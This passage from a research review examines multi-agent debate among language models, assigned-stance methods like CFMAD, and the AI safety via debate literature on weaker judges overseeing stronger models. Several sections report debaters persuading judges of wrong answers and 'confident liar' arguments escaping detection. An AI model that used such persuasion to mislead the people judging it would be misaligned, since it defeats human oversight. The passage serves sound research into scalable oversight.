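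Qian studied debates among reasoning models released in 2026: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The debates covered 50 survey questions without a correct answer, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. The study therefore measures only whether models change their positions, not how accurate they are.

Two or three models chose an answer independently and then replied to one another. For each reply, the model received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground, and the hostile one was to challenge positions and not agree without a substantive reason. Models reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet their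 final answer matched their first in 92% to 97% of cases.

In a further experiment, closer to assigned-stance debate, Qian privately ordered one debater to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering, then recorded how the other debater responded. The other debater reported leaning towards disagreeing with its opponent in 76.0% of cases, compared with 25.7% in the original debates. But it changed its chosen option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order, a difference of about four cases in 300.

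Some of the few changes might have happened without any debate, since Qian did not ask the models again without one. Keeping an opinion is also reasonable when the other side offers no new facts. On a factual question, an opponent could point to a specific mistake, so the other model might change its answer more often.

The models may also have kept their answers because their prompts included them. Before Qwen3.8-27B stated an answer, it assigned an average probability of 46% to the option it later chose. By its next turn, when the prompt included its own answer, the average was 93%. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer rather than to the debate.

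If newer models defend assigned answers as firmly as their own, fewer defenders will concede and the judge will have to decide more of the debates. GPT-3.5 defenders often conceded in CFMAD, but Qian's results can't establish whether current models would do the same, because a preset answer isn't one that the model chose.

### Errors that every copy shares

None of these five studies tests CFMAD or any other method that gives each debater a preset answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that adversarial roles would make the results worse, because debaters would attack more right answers, but they describe this as speculation. The strongest argument for adversarial roles comes from questions that Hao and colleagues left out of their debates because all five copies agreed.

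The published totals allow an estimate of how many of the answers that all five copies agreed on were wrong. Of GPT-4o's 24,500 first answers, 18,406 were right, but only about 1,918 of these were on the disputed questions. The five copies therefore agreed on a wrong answer to roughly 560 questions and on a right answer to about 3,290. The 560 shared errors are nearly half of the first majority vote's errors. An ordinary debate has little chance of correcting them, because no copy starts with a different answer.

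Assigned stances would create a dispute on those questions, but neither stance might be the right answer. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If CFMAD drew its second candidate at random from the nine that GPT-4o had not chosen, the right answer would be defended on only about 62 of the 560. Even if the judge chose correctly every time, accuracy over the whole test would rise by 1.3 percentage points, and overturning 2% of the 3,290 right answers would cancel that gain. The right answer is much more likely to be defended when the question is a true-or-false claim.

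This matters more as models become more consistent. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, and five copies of Qwen3-Plus on 337. Copies of such models have few disagreements to resolve through ordinary debate, so any large improvement has to come from questions on which they already agree.

CFMAD's critic may still help even though solitary review also works, since it helped GPT-3.5 more than self-reflection did. But Fang and colleagues did not test having several copies review their own freely chosen answers and then vote, which matched full debate with less compute when the model was GPT-4o. Comparing that method with CFMAD on Hover's true-or-false claims, using a current model and an equal number of tokens, would show whether assigned stances help more than simply asking again.

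## Whether a judge can tell the true case from the false one

CFMAD leaves the final decision to a judge, so it can reduce errors only if the debates help the judge recognize the right answer. Fang and colleagues expected the debates to help because they thought a justification for a wrong answer must contain errors that a critic can expose. The same idea underlies older research on using debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

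### The claim that lies are hard to defend

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI agents by having them debate before a human judge. Two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues stress that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

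"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to check the point still in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

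In this proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Training rewards them for winning, so if lying tends to lose debates, the agents should learn to be honest. CFMAD doesn't train its debaters, and at least one of them always has to defend a wrong answer.

Refuting a lie can also take a lot of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is impractical for long computations. The paper introduces debates in which the honest side can win with far fewer steps.

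Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, saw the whole picture and took turns revealing six pixels in total. The judge, an image classifier, saw only those pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. With debate, the honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though a win required beating all nine possible wrong digits.

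The lying program could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody reveals the coin. A debate about someone's birthday has the same problem if no copy of the model has learned the date.

### Judges who could not read the source

In early tests with people, arguments from debates of one or two turns about long stories did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

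In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with language models as debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked whether each quotation in the debate came from it. The table gives the judges' accuracy. In the middle row, a single adviser argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half.

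| What the judge had | Model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Without help, the model judge was guessing, so the debate gave it information it lacked. Much of that information came from the quotations. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and rose when they removed the arguments instead. The arguments seem to have helped the wrong side, as they did in Palta and colleagues' experiment.

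The model judge scored about 92% when it could read the story, so debate recovered only part of the accuracy lost when it couldn't. In CFMAD, the judge has the same question and evidence as the debaters, so a debate can help only by pointing out something the judge would otherwise miss.

Khan and colleagues also tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge and GPT-4 in every role. Debate was less accurate than a single copy of the model on nine of ten benchmarks, all except TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The comparison was somewhat unfair to debate, because the single copy's score was the best of several prompting methods.

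Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate across nine tasks. The debaters were instances of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models served as judges. Every question had two possible answers, one of them correct. When only the debaters could read the source article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article helped more.

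On text questions with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than answering alone. The Gemini 1.5 Pro case is the most like CFMAD, because the judge was the same model as the debaters.

CFMAD still improved GPT-3.5's results on Hover, where the judge could see all the evidence. This may be partly because its defenders often conceded. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer tended to concede, and they tried to prevent this because it makes the judge's task too easy. In CFMAD, a concession helps the judge if the model has learned the right answer, but misleads the judge if the model has learned a false one.

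### Refutations that the judge ignores

A debater can refute a false argument and still lose. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in its opponent's case.

Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because weak judges replaced the debaters' reasoning with their own. CFMAD's prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, which may therefore have hurt its accuracy less than one would expect.

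Newer models can benefit from a critic even when no information is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defend its solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct, with or without comments from a critic. The critic was another copy of the strong model and could agree or disagree with the solution.

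The table shows by how many points the critic changed the judge's macro-F1. It also shows how often the judge checked the solution itself, based on a review of its correct verdicts.

| Strong model and judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
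| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the one for Qwen3.5 122B shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion without checking it. Replies after the critic's opening statement added nothing measurable.

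In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. A designer who only wants fewer errors could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. The weaker judge matters in this research because it stands in for a human supervisor.

This result supports independent criticism more than assigned stances. Elasky and colleagues' critic agrees with a solution when it finds no error, so its disagreement suggests that the solution is wrong. Disagreement from CFMAD's critic doesn't suggest this, because that critic always has to disagree.

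### Assigned and chosen positions

Kenton and colleagues also examined what happens when a model chooses its position. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated the debater defending its answer as having chosen that side. This comparison shows how judges treat a strong model's own mistakes, but it can't show whether free choice makes debates more accurate, because they did not run new debates.

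On text questions with no hidden article, Gemini chose the right answer 84% of the time. When it chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice if they read a debate than if they heard only from an adviser defending that choice. But when it chose correctly, the opponent's arguments made judges somewhat less accurate, which is the same trade-off as in for-and-against debate.

A single adviser misled judges more often when it had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Hallucinations are also wrong answers that the model chose itself, so tests with randomly assigned falsehoods may make them look easier to catch than they are.

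### Arguing against a prior belief

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military may use for mass destruction. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed sides, leaving 145.

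The models debated one another on these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Carro and colleagues converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which the expected chance that a debater rated A beats one rated B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini had −88.3, which gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini. Carro and colleagues also gave each model separate ratings for defending its belief and for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their beliefs. When the debaters took turns, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini but large for GPT-4o and Claude. Claude was almost as persuasive as o3 when both defended their beliefs.

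Another test gave the opposite result. GPT-5 compared individual arguments that the same model had written for and against its belief, without knowing which was which. It more often preferred the arguments against the belief on relevance, clarity and use of evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may write more elaborate arguments when they argue against their beliefs, as people sometimes do when they lie.

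The opinions of the judge, Haiku, may explain why the models were more persuasive when defending their beliefs. In debates with simultaneous arguments, Haiku chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models were debating. Random choices would give about 58%. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' moral views, the debaters would win more often when defending those views even if their arguments were no better.

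These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't measure whether debate leads judges to the truth. Even if models argue better for what they believe, this helps reduce hallucination only when the belief is true. When a model repeatedly gives the same false answer, the debater defending that answer would have the advantage.

### Confidence and well-written arguments

If a judge can't rely on persuasiveness, it might use another sign that an argument is sound. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examined two possible signs: the probabilities a model assigned to the words it wrote, and another model's rating of its reasoning. One copy of GPT-4o mini argued for a range of scores for a student essay, and another criticized that argument. GPT-5 mini graded both copies on how well they followed instructions, explained their claims and cited evidence.

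Arguments written with higher confidence tended to get better grades, but the relationship was weak. The average rank correlation was 0.335 for the first agent and 0.177 for the critic, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the best.

Confidence was a better guide to serious failures, such as invented evidence. Given a randomly chosen flawed argument and a randomly chosen sound one, the confidence measure ranks them correctly about 80% of the time for the first agent and 63% for the critic. But GPT-5 mini also decided which arguments were flawed, so the test measures agreement with another model.

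Keramati and colleagues propose testing whether confidence or argument quality predicts correct answers to mathematical and factual questions, but they report results only for essays. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence that a judge could use either signal to detect a false answer.

### How accurate the judge has to be

A judge can be right most of the time and still make the system worse. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of questions on which the right answer has a defender, and j the judge's accuracy on those questions. If the judge picks only from the defended answers, the final accuracy is c × j. The debate improves on the first answer only if

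j > p ÷ c.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 five-option questions and gets 800 right. CFMAD sets up a debate between the model's favourite answer and one drawn at random from the other four. The random draw adds the right answer on about 50 of the remaining 200 questions, so the right answer is defended in 850 debates. A judge that is 90% accurate on those 850 gets 765 right, which is 35 fewer than without the debate. A judge that ignored the debates and always chose the model's favourite would get 800 right, so a judge has to be right on 94.1% of the 850 just to match that.

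The next table gives the break-even point for other starting accuracies. On true-or-false questions, both answers always have a defender, so the judge only has to be more accurate than the first answer.

| First answers right | Right answer defended, five options | Judge accuracy needed, five options | Judge accuracy needed, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 80.0% | 50% |
| 60% | 70.0% | 85.7% | 60% |
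| 70% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 70% |
| 80% | 85.0% | 94.1% | 80% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 97.3% | 90% |

The same formula shows why debate looks more useful when the text is hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues always included the right answer, so c was 1. Their model judge, which couldn't read the story, scored 48% without debate and 76% with it. For a model that could read the story and score 92%, 76% would be a drop in accuracy.

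Adding defenders raises c. With all five options defended, the judge in the example above would need only 80% accuracy to break even, but it would have to reject four false cases instead of one. That may be why accuracy fell as Fang and colleagues added defenders in their small test.
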